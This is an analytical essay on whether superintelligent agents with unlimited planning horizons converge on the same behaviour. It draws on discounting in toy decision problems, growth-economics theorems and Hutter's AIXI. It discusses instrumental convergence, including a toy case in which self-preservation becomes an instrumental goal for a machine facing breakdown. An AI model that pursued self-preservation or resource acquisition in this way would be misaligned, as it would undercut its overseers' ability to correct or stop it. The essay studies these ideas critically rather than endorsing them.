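# Do superintelligent agents with unlimited planning horizons all behave alike?

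## The claim, and what horizons and discounting mean

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means to a final goal. For example, a hospital and a chess club both need money, though neither exists to make money. The thesis matters in arguments about advanced AI because it would let people predict part of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal.

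In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, made a much stronger claim: any agent with an infinite planning horizon will put all its resources into increasing its own intelligence, whatever its final goal. An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its choices. On this view, a superintelligence (a machine far better than any human at reasoning and planning) that values paperclips would behave the same way for the foreseeable future as one that values human happiness.

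If that were true, it would be possible to predict such an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal, but not to infer its goal from its behaviour. Watching the paperclip agent for years would provide no evidence that it was not the happiness agent.

"Planning horizon" and "the same behaviour" can each mean several things, and the claim is true for some of these meanings and false for others. A toy example is enough to distinguish them.

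### A workshop with one decision

A machine whose final goal is paperclips can make one clip a day in its small workshop. It can also spend ten days building an extension, making no clips during that time, and then make two a day.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The agent moves between states (the small workshop, the building site at each stage of the work, the large workshop), and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state or action a number, here one point per clip. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation, such as "make clips in the small workshop forever" or "extend, then make clips forever". The extension earns no points itself, so it is an instrumental goal.

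After twenty days the two policies have produced twenty clips each, and from then on the extension leads. Which policy is better depends on how the agent weighs early clips against late ones. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a similar case. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the scores are 90 and 36. At these rates, the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that.

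### Discounting

The usual way to settle such comparisons is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), and this number is the effective horizon, roughly the span of time that carries most of the weight. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.00003. At γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps and the same reward has a weight of 0.90. A small change in γ near 1 is a large change in outlook.

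In the workshop, staying small forever is worth 1/(1−γ) and extending is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ). So the machine extends when 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above 0.933, an effective horizon of about 15 days.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that carry 95% of the weight | Value of extending, as a multiple of staying small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
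| 0.5 | 2 | practically 0 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 29 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | 59 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 299 | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 2,995 | 1.98 |

The 95% column uses the more careful definition from Aslanides's 2016 thesis, *AIXIJS*, which counts the steps until no more than a small share ε of the total weight is left. Here ε is 5%. The simpler 1/(1−γ) is a rule of thumb. Legg and Hutter write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead, but 36% of the weight lies beyond that point.

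An agent will also pursue a reward beyond its effective horizon if the reward is large enough. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where one branch pays 10 at once and the other leads to a delayed jackpot. The values it lists for the jackpot fit the formula 200γ⁴, which corresponds to a reward of 200 four steps later. With γ = 0.5, the agent's effective horizon is two steps, but it still chooses the jackpot because the discounted value is 12.5, more than the immediate 10.

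In their other fork, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². Agents with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 go right. Less patient agents go left because the 50 comes too late for them, and more patient agents go left because they give more weight to the loss that follows. The reward function is the same for all of them, so one goal can produce different behaviour at different values of γ. An observer who sees an agent go left cannot tell whether it is very shortsighted or very farsighted.

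### Four reasons not to build

Suppose four paperclip machines all decline to extend the workshop. The first plans only fifteen days ahead. It counts every clip in full, but within fifteen days it would make ten clips with the extension and fifteen without it. The second can plan any distance ahead but discounts later clips at γ = 0.9. The third values early and late clips equally but has a 10% chance each day of breaking down for good. The fourth must deliver its clips on day fifteen, and clips made after that count for nothing.

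One could describe each of the four as having a short planning horizon, but they differ in how far they look ahead, how much they care about later outcomes, how long they expect to exist, and the deadline for their goal. These differences become apparent as soon as circumstances change.

The impatient machine and the fragile one do the same calculations. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that discounting suits a process that ends with probability 1−γ at every step, such as a robot that can break down. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that a fixed risk and the matching discount give every policy exactly the same value. This equivalence holds only while the agent cannot alter the risk. Suppose both machines are offered a repair kit that takes a day to fit and cuts the daily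 risk of breakdown from 10% to 1%. The fragile machine can expect 10 clips without the kit and about 163 with it if it also extends, which is now worthwhile, so it fits the kit. The impatient machine was never going to break down, so fitting the kit would only waste a day. Self-preservation is therefore an instrumental goal only for the fragile machine, although the two had behaved identically until then.

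It also matters whether the agent knows the risk. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Sozou, show that an agent unsure of its daily risk should discount by a different curve, 1/(1+kt) in the simplest case, where t is the delay and k the average risk it expects. If that average equals the fragile machine's known risk, day 100 has a weight of about 0.09 instead of 0.00003. The weight is higher because a machine still running on day 100 was probably in a safe workshop all along. An agent that is unlikely to survive long can therefore still have good reason to plan for the distant future.

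The machine with the short planner differs from the others because only its planning is short-term, not its goal. How far ahead an agent should plan depends partly on how good its model of the world is. An agent with a poor model can do better, by its own standards, if it plans with a smaller γ than the one it uses to judge the result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this on randomly generated decision processes and replicated a 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that intermediate values of the planning discount did best, and that the best value rose as the agent had more data. *POMRL* (2022) uses the term "optimal effective planning horizon" for the horizon at which the agent's loss is smallest.

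Agents that learn by trial and error without a model show a similar gap. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to gather 40 rewards on a grid and scored them by the total they collected. The best effective horizon was 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 when they were further apart, and both did better than no discounting, which was also tested. So shortsighted behaviour is weak evidence of shortsighted values, because better data alone might lengthen an agent's plans without changing its goals.

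With a deadline, the machine's best action depends on the date as well as on the state of the workshop. If delivery is on day 100, the machine extends the workshop only when more than twenty days remain. Boutilier and colleagues contrast this with the usual discounted problem without an end, where the state alone determines the best action. They also describe tasks that finish whenever the agent reaches its goal, on a date that can't be fixed in advance. An order for fifteen clips is one such task. The machine fills it in fifteen days from the small workshop and in eighteen if it extends first, so even a very patient machine does not extend.

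An agent with an unlimited planning horizon might look ahead without limit, not discount future rewards, expect to exist forever, or have a goal with no deadline. These conditions are separate, so an immortal agent can still discount, with γ = 0.9 for example. Both workshop policies produce infinitely many clips, so without discounting, their totals are both infinite and can't be used to rank them.

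One repair is to score policies by average reward, the long-run reward per step. Extending then scores two, and not extending scores one. But the machine also averages two if it waits a million years before it starts to build, because no finite delay changes the long-run average. Average reward therefore lets the machine start at any time as long as it eventually extends, while a γ just below 1 requires it to start today. Both are reasonable ways to define "infinitely patient", but they lead to different predictions about what the agent does first, which is what the 2010 claim is meant to predict.

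### Three senses of "alike"

A second machine has the same abilities as the first, but its reward function counts staples, which it can also make at one a day, or two a day with the extension. If γ is above 0.933 for both machines, they spend the first ten days building the extension in exactly the same way. On day eleven, the first starts making clips and the second starts making staples. They share an opening, meaning that they act identically for a long first stretch and then differently.

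Sharing a policy is a much stronger condition, since it requires agents to act identically forever. A machine that values clips and one that values the income from clips do share a policy if clips are the only thing the workshop can sell. In realistic settings, it is hard to see why agents with goals as different as paperclips and happiness would always act the same, since each has to produce the thing it values at some point.

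Having means in common is a weaker claim than either. Suppose the staple machine rents a shed across the road while the clip machine extends its building. Both have gained room, but they may never do the same thing on the same day. Most of the philosophical literature uses this sense of the claim. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, for example, defines the thesis as the view that a wide range of ends have common means.

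The difference matters most for anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. If agents with different goals share a whole policy, their behaviour never reveals which goal each one has. If they share only an opening, it can't reveal the goal until the opening ends, which could be far too late. If they share only means, their goals may show at once in which shed they rent and what they store in it. Predictions weaken in the same order. Predicting that an agent will try to get more room is useful, but much less specific than predicting that it will spend the next ten days on this extension.

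### All goals, most goals, and goals without a ceiling

The 2010 claim covers every long-term goal, so a single exception refutes it. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep the meadow next door, where the extension would stand, as it is. The machine won't build the extension at any γ, and the more patient it is, the more reason it has not to.

The meadow example doesn't refute a claim about most goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) limits its convergence thesis to "a wide range of final goals" and "many intelligent agents". But "most" is meaningful only with a specified way of counting goals. A claim that holds for most reward functions drawn at random from all those possible for the workshop may not hold for most of the orders that customers actually place.

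A narrower class of goals requires ever more resources. The goal of making "as many clips as possible" has no ceiling, so more resources always help. By contrast, a machine might earn a point for every day on which at least fifteen clips are on the shelf. Its goal has no deadline, and it can be as patient as one likes, but once the clips are there, more resources add nothing. If thieves are about, the machine may need locks and guards, and then resources matter after all, though how far this objection extends is disputed. An unlimited horizon is a different property from an unlimited need for resources, and the 2010 claim gets much of its appeal from examples that have both.

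What a result about long-horizon agents implies therefore depends on its kind of horizon, its sense of "alike" and its range of goals. For instance, a proof that most reward functions favour the extension when γ is close to 1 would support the claim that machines with most goals begin the same way. It would not show what those machines make on day eleven, or whether the machine someone actually builds is one of the exceptions.

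## 1928–1967: What growth economics proved about very long plans

The workshop could expand only once, but the 2010 claim is about agents that can keep expanding. Economists had studied that case since the 1920s, using nations that save instead of machines that build. They asked how much a community that cares about the distant future should consume now and how much it should invest. Some of their theorems come close to the claim, and others show where it fails.

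### Invest, then spend

Suppose two machines each have enough money to buy 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples today. The money grows by 5% per step while invested. At step T, each machine must spend all its money, one to get as many paperclips as possible and the other to get as many staples as possible.

Both machines should invest for T−1 steps and then spend. If T is 101, the money grows for 100 steps and buys about 131,500 items, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131.5. An observer could not tell the machines apart during those 100 steps. If T is 1,001, they act alike for 1,000 steps, and this period can be made arbitrarily long by setting a later deadline.

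This example is about as favourable to the 2010 claim as an example can be, but it assumes that the same money serves both goals equally well and that waiting endangers neither.

As the deadline T grows, the best plans get closer to "always invest". But with no deadline, a machine that always invests never makes a clip or a staple, so the limit of the best plans is the worst plan available, no better than burning the money on the first day.

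No plan is best, because spending at step 102 beats spending at step 101, spending at step 103 beats that, and so on. Knowing that the machine wants "as many clips as possible" and has an infinite horizon is therefore not enough to predict what it does. You also need to know how it chooses when every option is worse than some other option.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a general version. At each step n, an agent can either produce n units of value and then nothing more, or postpone. An agent that takes the better option at every step postpones forever. Settling for "good enough" doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose a million clips would be enough, and the money can buy that many after 142 steps. Spending it then is satisfactory, but so is waiting one more step, because the money will buy even more clips. The same is true at every later step.

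The encyclopedia avoids this problem by judging whole strategies instead of single acts. "Never spend" then fails, while "spend after 142 steps" and "spend after a million steps" both pass. A machine that commits to a passing strategy will deliver its clips, but its goal doesn't determine which passing strategy it picks, so the clip machine and the staple machine could start to act differently at any time after step 142.

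An agent with a finite horizon can also postpone spending forever. If a machine looks one step ahead and makes a new plan at every step, it will plan today to spend tomorrow, then plan tomorrow to spend the day after, and so never spend. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, compare this kind of saver to a miser who grows very rich while living in poverty. The same problem later appeared in Marcus Hutter's theory of learning agents and in the objection that agents rewarded for keeping their options open would hoard them.

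### Discounting and diminishing returns

With a discount factor γ, each step of waiting multiplies the value of the money by 1.05γ. At γ = 0.94 this factor is 0.987, so the machine should spend at once. At γ = 0.96 it is 1.008, so the machine always gains by waiting and again has no best plan. The switch comes at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The two machines share no opening below that value and only invest above it.

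The effective horizons in these two cases are about 17 and 25 steps. A machine with an effective horizon of 25 steps is hardly a long-term planner, yet it hoards forever, because hoarding here depends on patience relative to growth.

*Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans's Nobel lecture (1975), describes the same threshold for a society that counts everyone's welfare equally while its population grows by 3% a year. An optimal path exists only if the society discounts utility by at least 3% a year. If planners refuse to discount and instead plan for only a century, the optimal plan concentrates consumption just before the end and runs down the capital. Koopmans called this a "terminal splurge" and thought it irrational and arbitrary. Step T in the machines' plan is the same kind of splurge, and the whole shared opening prepares for it.

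The all-or-nothing behaviour comes from counting every clip equally. Suppose instead that each machine has logarithmic utility, so that doubling the number of clips it buys in a step is always worth the same, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. It can now spend part of its money, c, at each step and let the rest of its stock k grow. It maximises

ln c₀ + γ ln c₁ + γ² ln c₂ + …

The value of holding a stock k is ln k/(1−γ) plus a constant. So at each step the machine picks the c that maximises ln c + (γ/(1−γ)) ln(k−c), leaving out constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c = γ/((1−γ)(k−c)), so c = (1−γ)k. The machine spends the share 1−γ of its stock at every step, whatever the growth rate.

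| γ | Share spent at each step | Stock after 100 steps (start = 1) | Spending after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 6% | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| 0.96 | 4% | 2.2 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48 | 0.48 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 119 | 0.12 |

After 100 steps, the machine with γ = 0.999 is richer than the one with γ = 0.99 but still buys fewer clips. It first buys more clips than the other machine at step 255.

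A clip machine and a staple machine with γ = 0.999 both invest 99.9% of their money and spend the remaining 0.1% on different things, starting with the first step. Someone who tracked only the size of their investments could watch for centuries without telling them apart, but anyone who saw their purchases could do so on the first day. So their opening behaviour is the same only in how they invest. More patient machines spend a smaller share of their money, but that share stays above zero for every γ below 1. It reaches zero only in the limit, where the machine again buys nothing.

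### Ramsey's saving rule

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it will last forever and doesn't discount later enjoyment. He considered such discounting "ethically indefensible". Without it, he had to sum enjoyment over endless time, and he made the sum finite by assuming that the enjoyment wealth can provide has an upper limit, which he called Bliss.

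Instead of adding up enjoyment, Ramsey added up how far enjoyment falls short of bliss. A nation that gets to bliss, or approaches it fast enough, has a finite total shortfall, and the best plan is the one with the smallest total. Plans that stay clear of bliss have an infinite shortfall and drop out. The resulting rule is

rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − present utility

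where marginal utility is the value of one more pound of consumption. John Maynard Keynes supplied a simple argument for it. Suppose a nation saves z pounds a year and considers spending one pound more. It gains the marginal utility of that pound. But its whole progress towards bliss is now delayed by 1/z of a year, so it has its present utility for that much longer and bliss for that much less. The loss is the gap between the two, divided by z. At the best rate of saving the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both sides by z gives the rule.

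In Ramsey's illustration, bliss has a utility of 8 and a family has an income of £500. If the family spends £200, its utility is 3 and spending another pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, which equals 8 − 3. The family has an infinite horizon and doesn't discount the future, so it saves 60% of its income, but it still spends 40% on living. Ramsey admitted that this saving rate is far higher than most people would recommend.

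Both bliss and marginal utility depend on what the family values, so perfectly patient families with different goals save at different rates. Ramsey worked out the case where marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power α. If α is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another pound to a quarter. Without discounting, a family that lives off its investments should save 1/α of its income, which is half if α is 2 and a quarter if α is 4. The formula works only if α is above 1. At α = 1, which is logarithmic utility, it gives a saving rate of 100%, and the problem of endless postponement returns.

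Ramsey's method poses a difficulty for the 2010 claim. It gives a perfectly patient agent a definite best plan because the agent's goal has a ceiling, or "bliss", against which to measure a plan's shortfall. A machine that wants ever more clips, each counting as much as the last, has no such ceiling.

Differences in patience can matter more than differences in taste. At the end of his paper, Ramsey imagined families that live forever in one economy and discount the future at different rates. In equilibrium, families whose discount rate is below the interest rate enjoy bliss and those whose rate is above it live at bare subsistence, even if they all value exactly the same things.

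### When growth runs out

It is a strong assumption that money grows at 5% forever. In Koopmans's version of the saving problem, each additional unit of capital adds less output than the one before, until the added output no longer exceeds depreciation. A community with a positive discount rate builds up its capital until one more unit adds output, net of depreciation, at exactly the discount rate, and stays there. A more patient community aims for a larger capital stock and consumes less at first.

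The utility function doesn't appear in the condition for the final capital stock. It affects how fast a community reaches that stock, but two communities with the same technology and discount rate end up with the same amount of capital even if they value consumption differently. Different goals do lead to the same means here. But both communities eventually stop growing, which limits what "growth first" can mean.

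*Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) studies a fishery of this type. Suppose that e fish left in a lake become e + 0.4e(1 − e/1000) fish a year later. The yearly surplus is largest, at 100 fish, when the owner leaves 500. The best long-run stock is 361 fish with γ = 0.9 and 487 with γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the best stock approaches 500 but goes no higher, because leaving more than 500 fish reduces the yearly surplus. An owner who spends the proceeds on clips and one who spends them on staples would keep the same number of fish in the lake.

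Khan and Stinchcombe prove that a perfectly patient plan reaches the best sustainable level from any starting stock above zero. Under their definition of perfect patience, changes confined to a finite number of years don't matter. Their result therefore doesn't determine how the plan begins, for the same reason that average reward doesn't.

Koopmans also considered an essential resource that people can only extract and consume. They have nothing to invest in, and they die when the resource runs out. Without discounting, the best plan is to consume at a constant rate from the first day, at the level that gives the most utility per unit of the resource. So a long horizon doesn't create an investment phase by itself. Whether an agent's intelligence can grow like the invested money, like the lake, or not at all depends on the agent's situation, not on the length of its horizon.

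### The turnpike theorems

Real economies have many kinds of capital. In the late 1950s and 1960s, economists proved a series of results which imply that, under certain conditions, planners' aims hardly affect which kinds they build up until near the end of the plan.

In a model that John von Neumann proposed in the 1930s, every production process turns stocks of goods at the start of a period into stocks at the end of it. Some mix of goods can grow with its proportions unchanged, at the highest rate that all the goods can sustain together. Economists call this path of balanced growth the von Neumann ray. Suppose one planner wants the largest final stock in the ratio of nine tons of wire to one of timber, and another wants the reverse. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued in 1958 that if the final date is far enough away, both planners should move to the ray, stay near it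 for most of the time and turn towards their own targets only near the end. They compared the ray to a turnpike, a fast toll road that is worth a detour on a long journey.

Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* sharpened the result in 1961. Under his conditions, every best path stays close to the ray except in a limited number of periods, and the limit doesn't depend on the length of the plan.

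The proof compares values at suitably chosen prices. On the ray, the value of the stocks grows at the full rate, say 5% a period. Outside a narrow band around the ray, it falls behind by at least a fixed fraction each period, say 1%. A crude plan is to discard whatever doesn't fit the ray's proportions, follow the ray to the end, and then use as much of the final stocks as fits the target. Suppose this plan achieves at least half of what full growth in value could deliver. The best plan must do at least as well, so it can't lose more than half by straying from the ray. Since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under one half, the best plan can spend at most 68 periods outside the band, which may be most of a 100-period plan but is under 1% of a 10,000-period plan.

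The conditions are demanding. Doubling all inputs must double all outputs, and the economy must not depend on land or anything else that it can't produce. Technology must stay the same, and the economy must start with some of every good. The stocks on the ray must be useful for the planner's target, and every departure from the ray must cause some loss. McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, generalised Radner's theorem to convergence on a flat face of the set of possible production plans, one that contains the ray. Planners then end up with the same family of production mixes but may choose differently within it. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, let technology change over time and found that, under some further conditions, the relative prices that go with efficient paths still converge.

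The turnpike theorem comes closer to the 2010 claim than any other theorem of the period. It establishes that agents with different final targets and very long plans take nearly the same path for nearly all of the time. But that path, the turnpike, is a balanced mix of whatever grows fastest together, which may or may not include much investment in intelligence. The theorem also limits how many periods a plan spends away from the turnpike but not when they occur, so some may come at the very start. Each plan also has a final date, without which the planners could stay on the turnpike forever and never deliver anything.

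The most restrictive assumption is in the title of Radner's paper, which continues "with Regard only to Final States". His planners don't care what happens on the way. There are also turnpike theorems for planners who do care, such as one who wants clips in every period and another who wants staples. For them, the turnpike is the highest-utility path the economy can sustain, which depends on the utility function. A planner who wants a steady supply of clips builds up clip-making equipment and keeps it. Planners with different utility functions can share a target stock in an economy with a single good, as in Koopmans's model and in the lake, but with many goods they generally have different turnpikes.

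These later theorems show that one planner's long plans resemble each other, whatever the stocks at the beginning and the end. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that, in the one-good case, the finite plan looks more like the infinite one as the final date gets further away. Here the limit of the best plans is itself a best plan, unlike in the case of the two machines with their growing money. But this doesn't make the plans of two planners with different tastes converge. Even for one planner, the versions with many goods and discounting generally require a γ close to 1, and with a small γ the best plan can cycle forever.

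### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. His approach shows that in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some single policy is optimal for every discount factor γ above a certain threshold below 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. Once γ passes that threshold, a patient agent can keep the same policy as γ rises further toward 1.

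The course notes *Blackwell Optimality* give a short proof. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that choose the action from the present state alone, and for each γ one of them is optimal. The value of each policy from a given starting state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. The ranking of the policies is therefore fixed above the last value of γ at which any two of them switch order.

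In the workshop, the ranking of the two policies switches once, at γ = 0.933, so building the extension immediately is Blackwell optimal, whereas average reward did not determine when to start. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues, the agent preferred left, then right, then left again as γ rose. The last switch is at about 0.72, so left is Blackwell optimal.

The theorem doesn't cover invested money that can grow without limit, because there are infinitely many possible amounts. If growth stops after 100 steps, the process becomes finite and a best plan exists. When each clip counts equally, the best plan for every γ above 0.952 is to invest for 100 steps and then spend. The clip machine and the staple machine therefore behave the same way for exactly the first 100 steps. Raising γ from 0.96 to 0.999999 doesn't lengthen this shared period, because its length now depends on the limit to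 growth.

The theorem also doesn't imply that two agents agree. Suppose a machine starts in a hallway with two doors, one leading to a clip factory and the other to a staple factory. Both are absorbing states, meaning the machine can never leave them. The clip machine gets 1 point for every step in the clip factory and 0 for every step in the staple factory, so the clip door is worth γ/(1−γ) to it and the staple door is worth nothing. It therefore takes the clip door at every γ above 0. The staple machine's rewards are reversed, so it always takes the staple door. Each has a Blackwell optimal policy, and the two policies differ from the first step. Greater patience only increases how much each machine would lose by taking the wrong door, from 9 points at γ = 0.9 to 999 at γ = 0.999.

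Patience does remove some disagreements. The same *Blackwell Optimality* notes analyse a server that can't interrupt a job and has two classes of customers, who arrive at random and pay different amounts. At a high discount rate, it can be best to sit idle while only low-paying customers are waiting, so that the server is free when a high-paying one arrives. At a low enough rate, if the server can keep up with demand on average, it is always best to serve high payers first and low payers whenever no high payer is waiting. This holds whether the high payers pay twice as much or a hundred times as much, so agents that value the two classes in very different proportions adopt the same policy once they are patient enough. An agent that ranks the classes in the opposite order gives priority to the other class, however patient it is.

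### Comparing infinite totals

Blackwell let γ approach 1 from below. If we instead set γ to 1 and add up all future rewards, plans like those in the workshop tie at infinity. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call the view that one option is better only if its total is greater "naive", because it implies that making two clips a day forever is no better than making one, even though it yields more every day.

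An agent that chose in this way would have no reason to prefer one option with an infinite total over another. It might build, hoard or make one clip a day forever. Such agents could be called alike only in their indifference, and we can't predict from that what any of them will do.

In the 1960s economists developed a better rule, the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965 and David Gale applied in 1967 to economies with many goods. In its simplest form, plan A is at least as good as plan B if from some date onwards A's running total is never below B's. Making two clips a day is therefore better than making one, because its total is higher from the first day. Extending the workshop is also better, because its total never falls behind after day twenty. Even a short delay makes a plan worse. A machine that makes one clip first and starts to build a day later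 ends up permanently one clip behind a machine that starts at once.

The criterion leaves some pairs of plans unranked. If A pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and B pays 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the lead changes at every step, so neither plan ever overtakes the other for good. A related principle, which Tarsney and Wilkinson call Sum of Differences, subtracts one plan's outcome from the other's at each moment and adds up the results. If C pays 0, 1, 1 and D pays 1, 0, 0, and they pay the same from then on, the differences are −1, 1 and 1, so C is better by 1. This works as long as the sum doesn't depend on the order of the terms. For A and B it does, so this principle can't rank them either.

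Order also causes another problem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. By the overtaking criterion the first sequence is better, since its running total is ahead from the second step onwards. Yet each sequence is just the other with its entries moved to different dates. An agent that didn't care when its clips appeared should presumably be indifferent between them. But then it would have to give up the principle that a sequence is better if it has more at some times and no less at any other, which was the reason for leaving plain totals behind.

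Even under this criterion, some problems have no best plan. For the two machines whose money grows at 5% forever, spending at any step is worse than spending one step later, and investing forever is worse than any plan that spends.

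## 2000–2017: Universal learning agents and the choice of a horizon

Unlike the planners in growth economics, who know how their economy works, a learning agent has to find out how its world works while acting in it. From 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a theory of the best possible agent of this kind, called AIXI. In 2010, some readers took the theory as evidence that all long-horizon agents are drawn to a single path.

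As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it, AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what produces these, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. An environment ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If one environment's program is ten bits shorter than another's, it starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then picks the policy π that maximises

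Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν. Environments that predict the observations badly lose weight as the agent goes along. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K, but the theory shows what an agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

AIXI needs a point at which to stop adding up future rewards, or weights on those rewards that shrink fast enough. The rest of the theory determines neither the stopping point nor the weights. Hutter called the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

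### Immortal agents are lazy

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. An agent receives only one reward, when it first takes a certain action. If it does so at step k, the reward is (k−1)/k, which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

An agent with a lifetime of m steps that counts all rewards equally waits until step m. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it gets 0.999. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had 0.99 by step 100. Hutter sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. The example of the growing money led to the same endless postponement, but the possible gains there had no ceiling, whereas here no plan can earn more than 1.

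A constant discount factor prevents this. Acting at step k is then worth γᵏ(k−1)/k, and waiting one more step is better as long as k² is smaller than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The agent therefore acts at about the square root of that horizon: at step 4 for γ = 0.9, step 32 for γ = 0.999 and step 317 for γ = 0.99999. If one machine received this offer in paperclips and another in staples, both would wait for the same number of steps. More patient machines would wait longer, but neither machine would build or learn anything while waiting.

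In Hutter's 2003 version of the example, an agent can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, and only the holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of m days, the best plan is to work for s days and then rest for s², where s + s² = m. Working in shorter stretches is worse, since alternating two days of work with four of holiday brings reward on only two thirds of the days. An agent that lives for 110 days works for 10 of them (9%), one that lives for 10,100 days works for 100 (1%), and one that lives for 1,001,000 days works for 1,000 (0.1%). The share of days spent working falls as the lifetime grows, but an agent that follows the limit of these plans works every day forever, because work is the best choice on any given day if the lifetime is long enough.

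Hutter wasn't sure how much this gap between very long and endless lives matters. He thought the choice of m might make little difference so long as m is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16). He also conjectured that the infinite limit is harmless in environments where distant times don't affect each other too strongly.

### Horizons that grow with age

A constant γ fixes one time scale for the agent's whole life, and Hutter objected that any such number is arbitrary. For any time scale, some tasks need a longer one. He instead proposed weighting each reward by its time step, counted from the start of the agent's life. Under quadratic discounting, for example, a reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)). At age 10, half of the remaining weight lies within the next 10 steps, and at age 1,000, within the next 1,000. Hutter compared this to people, who at age k perhaps plan for about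 the next k years.

The table compares such weights with the more familiar ones. Its horizon column uses Hutter's definition, the number of steps it takes to cover half of the remaining weight. For a constant γ, this is about 0.69 times the usual 1/(1−γ).

| Discount | Weight of a reward at step t | Effective horizon at age k | Farsightedness with age | Keeps to its plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
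| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m−k+1)/2 | Falls | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next h steps, then 0 | h/2 | Constant | No |
| Geometric | γᵗ | 69 for γ = 0.99 | Constant | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−k))^β | Depends on κ and β | Constant | No |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | k | Grows | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | About k² | Grows | Yes |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | Outgrows every computable function of k | Grows | Yes |

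Quadratic discounting is one case of power-law discounting, where the weight falls as a power of t and the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. In 2003 Hutter preferred the universal discount in the last row. It gives most weight to steps with short descriptions, so a reward at step 2^65,536 counts for more than a reward at most earlier steps. By 2006 he recommended the quadratic discount.

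The last column comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent like this makes a plan and then breaks it, although it has learned nothing new. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at age k gives to a reward at date t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent never changes its mind in this way, in any environment, exactly when

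d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

where αₖ depends on the agent's age but not on t. In other words, the relative weight of any two future dates must stay the same throughout the agent's life. If the weight depends only on the delay, each extra step of delay must then cut it by the same factor. That leaves geometric discounting as the only consistent choice of this type. Weights attached to dates satisfy the condition automatically, which is why an agent can become more farsighted with age and still keep to its plans.

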